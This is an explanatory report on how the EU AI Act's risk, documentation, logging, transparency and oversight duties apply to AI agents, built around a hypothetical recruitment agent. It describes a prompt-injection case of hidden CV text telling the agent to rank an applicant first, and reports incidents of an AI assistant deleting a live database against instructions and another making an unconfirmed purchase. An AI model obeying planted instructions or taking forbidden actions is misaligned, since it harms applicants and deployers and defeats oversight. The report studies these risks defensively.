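# Risk management, documentation, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight: what AI regulation requires and how far it fits AI agents

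## The five duties, where they come from, and what makes an agent different

Laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) impose much the same five duties on the people who build and use it: risk management, documentation, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets out all five in the most detail. It entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for systems that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that sorts CVs and software that scores exams.

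*AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, also uses hiring as one of its two examples to explain why the rules exist. It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system put an applicant at an unfair disadvantage. AI agents make this harder because they work towards a goal by operating other software. By the time an agent rejects an applicant, it may have taken twenty actions, several of which changed something outside the agent.

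### What each duty requires

The duty of risk management requires the maker of a system to work out what harm it could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce that harm and test the result. The maker must keep doing this for as long as the system is in use, and must also account for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Documentation means a technical file that describes what the system is for, how it works and how its maker tested it. The maker writes the file before the system goes on sale and keeps it up to date, so that authorities can use it to check whether the system complies with the law.

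Record-keeping concerns logs, which a system generates automatically to record events while it runs. Unlike the technical file, which describes how the system should behave, a log shows what it did on a particular day.

Transparency means giving organisations that use a system instructions good enough for them to interpret its output and use it properly, and letting the public know when they are dealing with AI or looking at something AI has generated.

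Human oversight means that people can follow what the system is doing, overrule it and stop it. How much oversight the law requires depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

| Duty | Article of the AI Act | What answers it in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Tests, and limits on what the system can do |
| Documentation | 11 and Annex IV | A technical file on purpose, design, test results and versions |
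| Record-keeping | 12 | A log that the system writes automatically |
| Transparency | 13 and 50 | Instructions for the organisation that uses the system; notices and machine-readable marks for the public |
| Human oversight | 14 | Approval steps, a way to overrule an output, a stop control |

Article 50 applies more widely than the other articles in the table, because it covers systems that interact with people or generate content whether or not they are high-risk.

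### A law on the model of product safety

The AI Act takes its structure from European product-safety law, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Before selling a product, a manufacturer must decide what it is for, check it against the legal requirements, sign a declaration that it meets them and attach the CE marking. National authorities inspect products afterwards and can order dangerous ones off the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act as combining bans on some practices with a system of checks that follows this older legislation.

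In the AI Act, the provider takes the place of the manufacturer. *Article 3*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the amended text, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority; people who use AI in their private lives do not count. An employer that builds a recruitment tool for its own use is both provider and deployer.

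A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product already covered by the safety rules listed in Annex I of the Act, or its provider may intend it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

The AI Act takes four assumptions from product-safety law, which suits goods that leave the factory finished. The first is that there is a finished product. The main legal moment is the "placing on the market", when someone first makes the system available in the EU. A later change requires a new assessment only if it is a substantial modification, which means that the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and that it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The second assumption is that the product has a stated purpose, because the Act classifies a system largely by the use the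 provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The third is that the product has a single maker, the provider, who bears most of the duties. The fourth is that the product is checked before sale, through a conformity assessment that the provider of a recruitment system carries out itself.

The Act goes well beyond older product law in requiring standards to cover fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the Commission's Joint Research Centre which found that no other product standards of this family have to do so. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint, but whether a ranking of job applicants is discriminatory depends on the applicants, the job and the comparison chosen. The bodies that assess products have little experience of such questions.

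### When the duties apply

The Act takes effect in stages, and the 2026 amendment postponed the most demanding one. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

According to the Official Journal, the European Parliament adopted its position on the regulation on 16 June, the Council of national ministers took its decision on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed the text on 8 July, the date in the regulation's title. The law firm Cooley gives 29 June as the adoption date. The Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May, which is a mistake because neither institution had taken its final vote by then.

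The stages now run as follows, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training in AI ("AI literacy") and the first bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and on which others build systems |
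| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

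The delay is 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Recital 40 of the amending regulation attributes it to late technical standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own decision that the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council both refused and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Companies therefore have a date to plan for, but the duties will start in December 2027 even if some of the standards are still missing. The substance of the high-risk duties hardly changed. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, warns clients against treating the extra time as a reason to wait, because risk management and technical documentation take a long time to build.

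Of the five duties, only the part of transparency that comes from Article 50 is in force for a recruitment system in December 2026. Risk management, documentation, logging, instructions for deployers and human oversight become binding a year later.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption may help the maker of an agent less than the maker of a scanner, because agent builders often replace the underlying model or add a tool, and one of those changes will probably count as significant eventually.

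### What makes a system an agent

A chatbot can write a rejection letter, but a recruiter then decides whether to send it. An agent sends it. Nannini and colleagues list five features that set agents apart from other AI systems:

- planning, in which the system breaks a goal into smaller tasks and decides their order
- tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as a database query, an email or a payment
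- intermediate steps that the system takes without a person approving each one
- effects on outside systems, for example a message that has gone out or a record that now reads differently
- adaptation, in which the system looks at the results of its actions and adjusts its plan, often with the help of a memory that lasts from one task to the next

These features come in degrees. Some agents ask for confirmation before every action and others run through dozens of steps alone.

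The AI Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains why it may not need one. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent meets every part of this definition. It usually also contains a general-purpose AI model, so the rules for those models are relevant. But the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", and companies that build them have had to work out most of the details themselves.

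The Act comes closest to a category for agents in a line of Annex XIV, which the July 2026 amendment added. The annex lists codes for the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk systems, and one code for emerging technologies names "Agentic AI". The code describes what an assessor is competent to examine and creates no duties for agents. It does not affect recruitment systems, which do not go to an outside assessor.

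Gardhouse and colleagues recount a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees asked for, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to anyone who asked. After a month the shop had lost money. A later version did much better in the same office, but when the Wall Street Journal tried it in its newsroom, the agent lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved since then, but the way the losses arose is still instructive. They built up over weeks of separate decisions, under pressure from customers who had noticed that the agent was easy to persuade. Testing single answers before launch would have revealed little of this.

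That kind of failure is hard to reconcile with all four assumptions of product-safety law. What an agent does depends on the tools, permissions and data it receives after the sale, so the system the provider tested may differ from the one the deployer runs, and the product is never quite finished. A general agent can handle invoices in the morning and job applications in the afternoon, so a stated purpose describes its use poorly. The model, the agent and the tools often come from different companies, so no single maker sees the whole system. An agent's behaviour can also drift long after the check before sale, with no release or update to mark the change.

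Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a law which regulates AI as a set of separate technical objects will miss risks that arise from where an agent works and what it has permission to do, and that lawmakers need to change their approach soon. Nannini and colleagues, who write for companies that have to comply, think the existing framework already covers agents in principle. They advise companies to start with an action inventory, a complete list of what the agent can do to outside systems, the data it touches and the people it can affect. But they also think a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Both papers treat the duties as binding on high-risk agents, but they differ on whether a provider can describe an agent's possible actions well enough in advance for the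 duties to work. The answer is likely to depend on how many tools the agent has and how freely it can use them.

### A recruitment agent as an example

As a hypothetical example, a software company builds a recruitment agent on another company's general-purpose model and sells it under its own name, which makes the software company the provider. A large employer, the deployer, uses the agent to fill vacancies and receives about 3,000 applications a month. The agent has access to the employer's applicant database, a mailbox, the recruiters' calendars and web search, and it can order reports from a background-check service. It ranks the applicants, rejects some by email and invites others to an interview, and no recruiter approves the steps in between.

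Each application takes about 20 recorded steps, which adds up to some 60,000 steps a month. The agent opens the CV and compares it with the job requirements. It may search the web for a former employer it does not recognise, order a background check and read the report. It then scores and ranks the applicant. If the score is high enough, it finds a free hour in an interviewer's calendar and sends an invitation. If not, it writes a rejection. Either way, it updates the database. It also keeps notes on which candidates the recruiters hired and uses these notes when it ranks new candidates, so it may choose differently in June than it did in January.

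Annex III lists recruitment at point 4(a). As Nannini and colleagues note, an agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates is therefore high-risk, whatever its provider calls the technology. An agent with the same architecture that only summarised meeting notes would face at most the transparency rules of Article 50. The recruitment agent writes to applicants, so Article 50 already applies to it.

Suppose the background-check service returns a report on a different person with the same name. The agent lowers the applicant's score, the applicant falls below the cut-off, and a rejection email goes out a few minutes later. The model responded to the report much as its makers intended. The error came from an outside company, affected the ranking, and reached the applicant through the employer's email. Tracing it afterwards requires a log that connects the report to the score and the score to the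 email. To prevent the mistaken rejection, the provider would have had to anticipate mistaken identity before the sale and add a check between the report and the email.

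## Deciding whether a system is covered

The AI Act's classification of the recruitment agent determines whether its provider has a legal duty to anticipate mistaken identity. Article 6 contains the test, which the provider must apply before selling the system or putting it into service. The provider first asks whether the software is an AI system, then whether it is part of a regulated product, then whether its intended purpose appears in Annex III, and finally whether an exception applies.

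The most detailed reading of Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the national authorities that enforce the Act will use them as a starting point, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* by the compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy. The Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The latest developments that Uuk (2026) listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November did not include adoption of the guidelines, so providers were still working from the May draft, whose wording may change.

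### AI systems, regulated products and listed uses

Most software that makes decisions automatically is easy to classify under the Act. A script that archives every job application received after the deadline follows a fixed rule and infers nothing, so the Act probably doesn't cover it, even though the script can keep someone from getting a job. Agents are covered because they infer their next step.

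Article 6(1) sets two conditions for AI in products. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That product must also need an assessment by an outside body before sale. Software that helps steer a surgical robot could meet both conditions. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) advises companies to check whether rules for their own sector, especially the Machinery Regulation, change the route to compliance. The recruitment agent is not part of any such product, so its provider moves on to Article 6(2) and Annex III.

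| Area in Annex III | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| 3. Education and vocational training | Deciding on admission; marking; detecting cheating |
| 4. Employment | Recruitment; promotion and dismissal; monitoring of workers |
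| 5. Essential services and benefits | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scores; pricing of life and health insurance |
| 6. Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence |
| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | Examining visa and asylum applications |
| 8. Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges; influencing elections |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it serves one of the specific uses that the annex lists. In employment, for instance, the Commission's draft leaves out a tool that answers new employees' questions about training schedules, because recruitment is over by then. It also leaves out a tool that candidates use to improve their own CVs, because the employer does not control it. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the Act gives it.

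Adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override it. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are the main input to the decision. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the high-risk classification, so a provider cannot use it to avoid that classification.

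### The exceptions and the rule on profiling

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it meets any one of four conditions. The draft illustrates each of them with examples from the workplace:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking a lawyer's membership number against the bar's official register.
- It improves the result of human work that is already complete, such as the wording of a promotion report after the manager has settled the rating.
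- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished assessment unless a person properly reviews it. An audit of anonymised hiring records for signs of bias would qualify.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make, for example by converting CVs into a common file format.

In all four cases the system has no material influence on the outcome. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A tool that sorts applications by the level of education applied for can qualify. Because labelling a document as more or less useful involves a judgement, a tool that does this cannot. Some of the drafting is still rough. For example, the Commission describes software that organises CVs in a searchable database as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the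 paragraph on preparatory tasks, although the software is exempt under either.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of these exceptions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Predicting from people's records who will do a job well is profiling, but sorting them by age or height may not be. The rule probably exists because the exceptions are for systems with little influence on decisions about people, and a profile is already an assessment of a person.

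The rule also applies when the people profiled are not the candidates. One of the Commission's examples is a system that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring pattern and, in doing so, evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who hold the interviews. The system might otherwise qualify for the exception because it detects patterns, but it loses the exception because it profiles the recruiters, even if it never scores a candidate.

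The recruitment agent scores applicants on their work history and the results of a background check. This is profiling, so its provider cannot claim an exception, and the agent remains high-risk.

A provider that relies on an exception decides for itself whether the system meets the conditions. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must document the system's purpose, the listed use it falls under, the exception and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in a public EU database. Lewis Silkin points out that the July 2026 amendment kept these duties. Authorities can ask for the assessment at any time and, if they disagree with it, order the provider to comply with the full duties. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages customers to check the database entry before they buy.

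### How sales material fixes the purpose

The purpose of a specialised product is usually clear to the provider and to everyone else. But agents are often sold for general office work, and then their classification depends on how the provider describes them.

Suppose a company sells an office agent that can open files, read email and fill in forms. The website offers help with any kind of paperwork, and a sales video shows the agent shortlisting job applicants, but the terms of service forbid customers to use it for recruitment. On the European Commission's reading, the agent is high-risk, because merely excluding a use in the terms is not enough when the provider's examples or general presentation promote that use.

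A provider that says nothing about high-risk uses can end up in the same position. If its materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use, the Commission will treat the system's purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a capable office assistant can read CVs, so its provider would have difficulty arguing that its use in recruitment was unforeseeable.

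To keep the assistant outside the high-risk category, the provider has to state the limits clearly and concretely in all its materials, from the instructions to the sales brochure. The draft's chapter on intended purpose doesn't mention a technical block that would make the assistant refuse job applications. A company could therefore move its product out of the category by rewriting its documents without changing the software.

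Foreseeability is an awkward test of whether a use is part of a system's intended purpose, because the Act also has a category of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose. Sorting job applications with an office assistant is foreseeable whether or not the provider has excluded it, but it counts as misuse if the provider has excluded it in all its materials and as part of the intended purpose if the provider has left it open.

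### Agents built from several parts

A provider might try to avoid the classification by splitting an agent into three modules: one that puts CVs into a standard format, one that ranks them and one that arranges interviews. The draft exempts interview scheduling when a separate system does it, because the task is purely logistical, and the module that formats CVs would probably be exempt too.

The European Commission prevents this by assessing the modules together if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It applies the same principle to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields describes a "limited carve-out" that excludes a component only if it is genuinely separable, does procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

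The draft is less consistent about agents than this summary suggests. One paragraph covers linked actions only when together they serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph, read literally, denies the exceptions to any system that is part of an agentic system, whatever the agentic system's purpose. It also refers to a paragraph on a different subject, the meaning of "natural persons", so the wording may be unfinished. The first paragraph's narrower rule makes more sense, since a module that formats CVs does not become dangerous because an agent calls it. Both rules give the same result for the recruitment agent, because the interview invitation depends directly on the ranking.

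### One assistant, two kinds of work

Suppose a customer uses the office assistant to sort invoices on Monday and job applications on Tuesday. The software is the same on both days, and the Act does not reclassify it for each task.

If the maker sold the assistant without limits on its use, it is high-risk from the start, and the maker owes the full set of duties even if the customer uses it only for invoices and never hires anyone. If the maker consistently excluded recruitment, the assistant is outside the high-risk category, and a customer who later uses it for recruitment may take on the provider's duties by giving it a new purpose. This change may come from one employee who gives the assistant a folder of CVs because it handled invoices well. The maker and the customer's management may never find out.

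Some lawyers and researchers think the purpose test can handle this. Nannini and colleagues see the absence of a legal category for agents as a deliberate choice, which spares lawmakers from updating the definition whenever the technology changes. They think an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it works, the outside actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters much less, since most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. The Commission's draft supports this view because it treats general agents as high-risk unless their makers set clear limits. The law firm Hogan Lovells worries that the draft covers too much, calling the approach "a very significant expansion" that could impose the high-risk rules on providers and deployers of general-purpose chatbots and agents.

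The opposite view is that the test leaves most agents outside the full duties, and Nannini and colleagues' own survey of common uses gives this some support. Among agents for customer service, coding, accounting, sales, research and recruitment, only the recruitment agent is high-risk in its ordinary use. An accounting agent that checks invoices and triggers payments can quickly lose a company a lot of money, but it becomes high-risk only if it starts to assess people's creditworthiness. Annex III classifies systems by the area of life in which they are used and does not take into account how much they can do without approval. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this kind of gap.

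The purpose test works well for agents with a single job. It works less well for general agents, because two assistants with the same abilities can fall into different categories if one maker's lawyers describe their product's purpose more carefully, even though an applicant wrongly rejected by either assistant suffers the same harm. Much will depend on whether the Commission keeps its rule on broadly marketed systems in the final guidelines. Guidance specific to agents may take longer. According to Uuk, the Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act, discussed agents at its 16 November meeting, but only as a possible topic for future work.

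### Listing what an agent can do

Because an agent's legal position depends so much on its actions, Nannini and colleagues put the action inventory ahead of any label for the technology. An inventory for the recruitment agent might look like the table below. All five duties apply to the agent as a whole, and the last column lists those that matter most for each action.

| Action | System touched | Data | Person affected | Duty triggered |
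|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the CV and compares it with the job | Applicant database | Education, work history | Applicant | Risk management: tests for discrimination |
| Looks up a former employer | Web search | Employer's name, search results | Applicant | Record-keeping: which page the agent relied on |
| Orders a background check and reads the report | Outside checking service | Identity details, findings | Applicant, and anyone with the same name | Risk management: an identity check before the report counts |
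| Scores and ranks | Applicant database | CV, report, notes on past hires | Applicant and competing applicants | Documentation and human oversight; GDPR rules on automated decisions |
| Books an interview and sends the invitation | Calendar, mailbox | Contact details, any accessibility requests | Applicant, interviewer | Transparency under Article 50 |
| Sends a rejection | Mailbox | Contact details, outcome | Applicant | Human oversight and record-keeping; Article 50; GDPR rules on automated decisions |
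| Updates the applicant's status | Applicant database | Score, outcome | Applicant | Record-keeping |
| Saves notes on who was hired | Agent's memory | Recruiters' choices | Future applicants | Risk management and documentation: changes in behaviour over time |

Even booking an interview, seemingly the most harmless action on the list, can reveal a disability to the agent if a candidate requests a sign-language interpreter. If the agent uses the same memory to rank candidates, that information could affect the candidate's score. The notes on past hires affect people who have not yet applied, and the tests before launch will not include any of them.

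The background-check service needs its own inventory entry because it may be a high-risk AI system. The Commission's draft describes a tool that combines employment records, financial data and online activity into a risk score for each applicant, and classifies it as high-risk because it profiles people. If the outside service works this way, the recruitment agent feeds one high-risk system's output into another. If the service only sends copies of official records, its classification may differ, but the agent still uses those records to rank applicants.

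An inventory is much harder to complete for the office assistant than for the recruitment agent, whose provider can go through its five tools one by one. An assistant with a web browser can fill in almost any form on the internet, so its maker can list the tools and permissions but not every action they make possible. Removing a tool or restricting it to certain websites shortens the list and makes the classification easier to defend.

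### Coding and customer-service agents

A coding agent may have more technical power than the recruitment agent. It writes and tests code, saves it to a shared repository and puts it on a test server, with access to a terminal and cloud systems. Annex III lists none of these uses. According to Nannini and colleagues' survey, the main rules that apply to the agent are the transparency rules of Article 50 and, if the code ends up in products with digital elements, the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of such products. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity identifies open-ended code execution as a risk, so a system can pose a serious technical danger without being classified as high-risk.

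The result could change if the coding agent also measured how quickly each developer worked and reported this to their manager. It would then fall under point 4(b) of Annex III, which covers the monitoring and evaluation of workers. The Commission's draft treats tools differently if they support people in their work, show the information only to the worker concerned and are not designed to push that person to produce more.

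A customer-service agent that looks up orders, answers questions and pays refunds deals with the public and handles personal data, so it must follow Article 50 and the GDPR. Wrongly refusing a refund can sometimes cost the customer money, but deciding refunds is not a listed use. Nannini and colleagues warn that the agent can become high-risk if a company connects it to credit or insurance decisions. For example, if a bank's agent moves from explaining a loan to assessing whether the caller can repay it, it is evaluating a person's creditworthiness, which is a listed use under point 5(b), even though the conversation may sound much the same to the caller.

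## Finding, reducing and testing risks

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the provision as it has stood since July 2026, requires providers to manage risk in a continuous cycle of four steps. It also specifies the order in which they should consider measures against a risk and how they must test the system.

### The four steps of risk management

The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose. It can go through the action inventory line by line and ask what happens if the agent performs an action badly, or performs it well using wrong information. The risks include mistaken identity in the background check and discrimination in the CV review, for example if the agent marks applicants down for an employment gap that was parental leave.

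The next step is to estimate how likely and how serious the risks are, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a recruiter might misuse the agent by running it on the company's own staff to decide whom to make redundant. According to *Recital 65*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, the provider doesn't have to train the system further to deal with such misuse, though it should consider doing so. Blocking the agent's access to staff files would be simpler than further training.

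The provider then adds any risks found through monitoring after release, and finally adopts measures against the risks it has found. But the wording of this last step mentions only the risks from the first step, which leaves out misuse and the results of monitoring. A later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks from the whole process. That is the more sensible reading, because a continuous process would achieve little if the provider could ignore what it learned after release.

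Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design and development, or by giving technical information. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which would matter if the employer used the agent to fill apprenticeships.

A provider that builds on another company's model starts with less information than these steps require. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a list of questions for recruitment systems of this kind. They conclude that the provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. The recruitment agent's provider can measure how the model treats 1,000 CVs but may lack the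 information to explain the results.

### Design first, warnings last

Under Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, and then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them.

The provider could design out the risk of mistaken identity by keeping background reports out of the ranking, so that a recruiter orders one only after an interview. If the reports stay in the ranking, the provider can add a control, such as a small program that compares the date of birth on the report with the one on the application and blocks the report if they differ. A warning about namesakes in the manual would be the cheapest measure but would do little good, because no recruiter sees the report before the rejection goes out.

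Technical feasibility is a demanding standard because a provider can nearly always remove a feature. Article 9 softens it by covering only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce, but it doesn't specify how much convenience or revenue a provider must give up.

After taking these measures, the provider has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Some industries have figures for this. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The AI Act gives no figure. A recruitment system does not go to an outside assessor, so the provider makes the judgement itself, and the applicants who bear the remaining risk have no say in it.

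### Limiting what the agent can do

The most dependable measures for an agent are usually limits on its actions. For example, an agent without permission to delete records cannot delete one by mistake.

| Feature | In the recruitment agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | It can change an applicant's status but cannot delete records, and it can write only to people who have applied | It sends the wrong message to the right person |
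| Limits on volume and spending | It can send at most 200 rejections a day and has a monthly budget for background checks | Mistakes stay below the limit |
| Reversible actions | A rejection waits 24 hours before it leaves the mailbox | Nobody looks at it during that time |
| Separate test environment | New versions run on invented applicants, with a mailbox that delivers nothing | Real CVs are stranger than invented ones |
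| Checks outside the model | A program compares identity details before a report can affect the score | The report is on the right person but contains an error |

The employer receives 3,000 applications over 20 working days, or about 150 a day, so a limit of 200 rejections would not interfere with normal work. It would stop an agent that had started to reject everyone in the database, but it would not catch individual mistaken rejections.

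Many of these limits depend on the deployer, whose IT department decides which mailbox and database fields the agent can reach. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that the Act requires so little of deployers here. They count only two deployer duties that bear on performance, monitoring and keeping logs, although the deployer may have more control over a working agent than anyone else. The provider can partly make up for this by putting the limits in the instructions for use, which deployers must follow.

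### Why the limits belong outside the model

A provider could also tell the model never to delete a record. This makes deletion less likely but still possible, because the instruction is only one of many pieces of text that the model reads. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents that illustrate the limits of instructions. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

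Applicants also write text that the model reads. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the agent to rank them first. This is prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent processes. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, regard it as a way around authorisation, because it lets a stranger use the powers that the employer gave the agent.

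Their remedy is to have a separate program check each tool call when the agent proposes it and decide whether to carry it out. The program considers who delegated the task, what the action is, what it would affect and under what circumstances. For a rejection, it might check that the recipient applied for this vacancy, that the background report passed the identity check and that the agent is still below its daily limit. It would not detect an unfair score. The hidden line in the CV could therefore still move the applicant up the ranking, but it could not make the agent send the whole applicant database to an outside address.

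Security engineers have followed these principles for decades. Surapani and colleagues found few documented systems in which people can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated and contest them afterwards. They also list how to limit the cumulative effect of an agent's actions among the main unsolved problems. In recruitment, for example, 500 rejections might each pass the check but together exclude nearly every applicant over 50.

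Nannini and colleagues argue that any European standard based on Article 15 will have to address permissions in a tool-using system's architecture, outside the model. The cybersecurity standard was still a working draft when they wrote in April 2026.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how the provider measured its accuracy.

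Robustness means the system copes as well as possible with errors and faults, whether they arise inside it or come from the people and systems it interacts with. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If the background-check service stops responding, a fail-safe agent puts the application on hold instead of scoring the applicant without the report.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The recruitment agent's notes on past hires could create this risk. If recruiters hire mostly from two universities, the agent may start to rank graduates of those universities higher. The recruiters then see and hire more of them, which confirms the pattern. The provider could keep the notes out of the ranking, or regularly compare rankings made with and without them.

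For cybersecurity, the article lists several kinds of attack, including tampering with training data or ready-made components and inputs designed to make the model err, such as the hidden line in the CV. Recital 19 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, explains that a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration under that Act covers them.

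*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) pairs these requirements with checks that an assessor can carry out. These include stress tests with extreme loads and unusual cases, faults introduced deliberately in conditions close to real use, and simulated attacks. The paper also suggests checking that a person can take over after a failure and that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A provider could apply most of these checks to an agent by making its tools fail, for example by having the calendar return an error or the checking service return an empty report.

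### Testing against thresholds set in advance

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market and, as appropriate, during development. The provider must define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand, which prevents it from choosing whichever measure makes the finished product look best. For the recruitment agent, one threshold might be that at most one application in 1,000 receives a report on the wrong person.

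The lower the failure-rate threshold, the more tests the provider needs. About 300 independent runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For a failure rate below 0.1%, the provider needs about 3,000 such runs, which is as many applications as the employer receives in a month. A demonstration with 50 CVs is too small to establish either rate with that confidence.

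Rabanser and colleagues offer twelve metrics for which thresholds could be set, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure the consistency of outcomes, they run each task several times, calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and average the result over all tasks. If an applicant meets every requirement and the agent invites her in four runs out of five, the success rate is 80%, but the consistency score is only 0.36. An agent that wrongly rejected her all five times would score 1, so the metric is useful only alongside a measure of success.

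The researchers' safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of its runs still scores 0.99. At that rate, the employer would see 30 such violations a month. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages can hide rare disasters.

The researchers applied the metrics to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked on 165 general tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, with five runs per task. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Most coped well with technical faults, but many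 did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Two employers who describe the same job in different words might therefore get different shortlists.

Progress on safety was clearer, with the newest models tested breaking far fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The study covers only two benchmarks, neither about recruitment, and models newer than those tested may do better. It still gives providers a reason to test consistency separately, since a more capable model is not automatically more consistent.

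Rabanser and colleagues also recommend stricter thresholds for agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a recruiter who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable if it sent rejections to applicants itself.

### How errors add up over 20 steps

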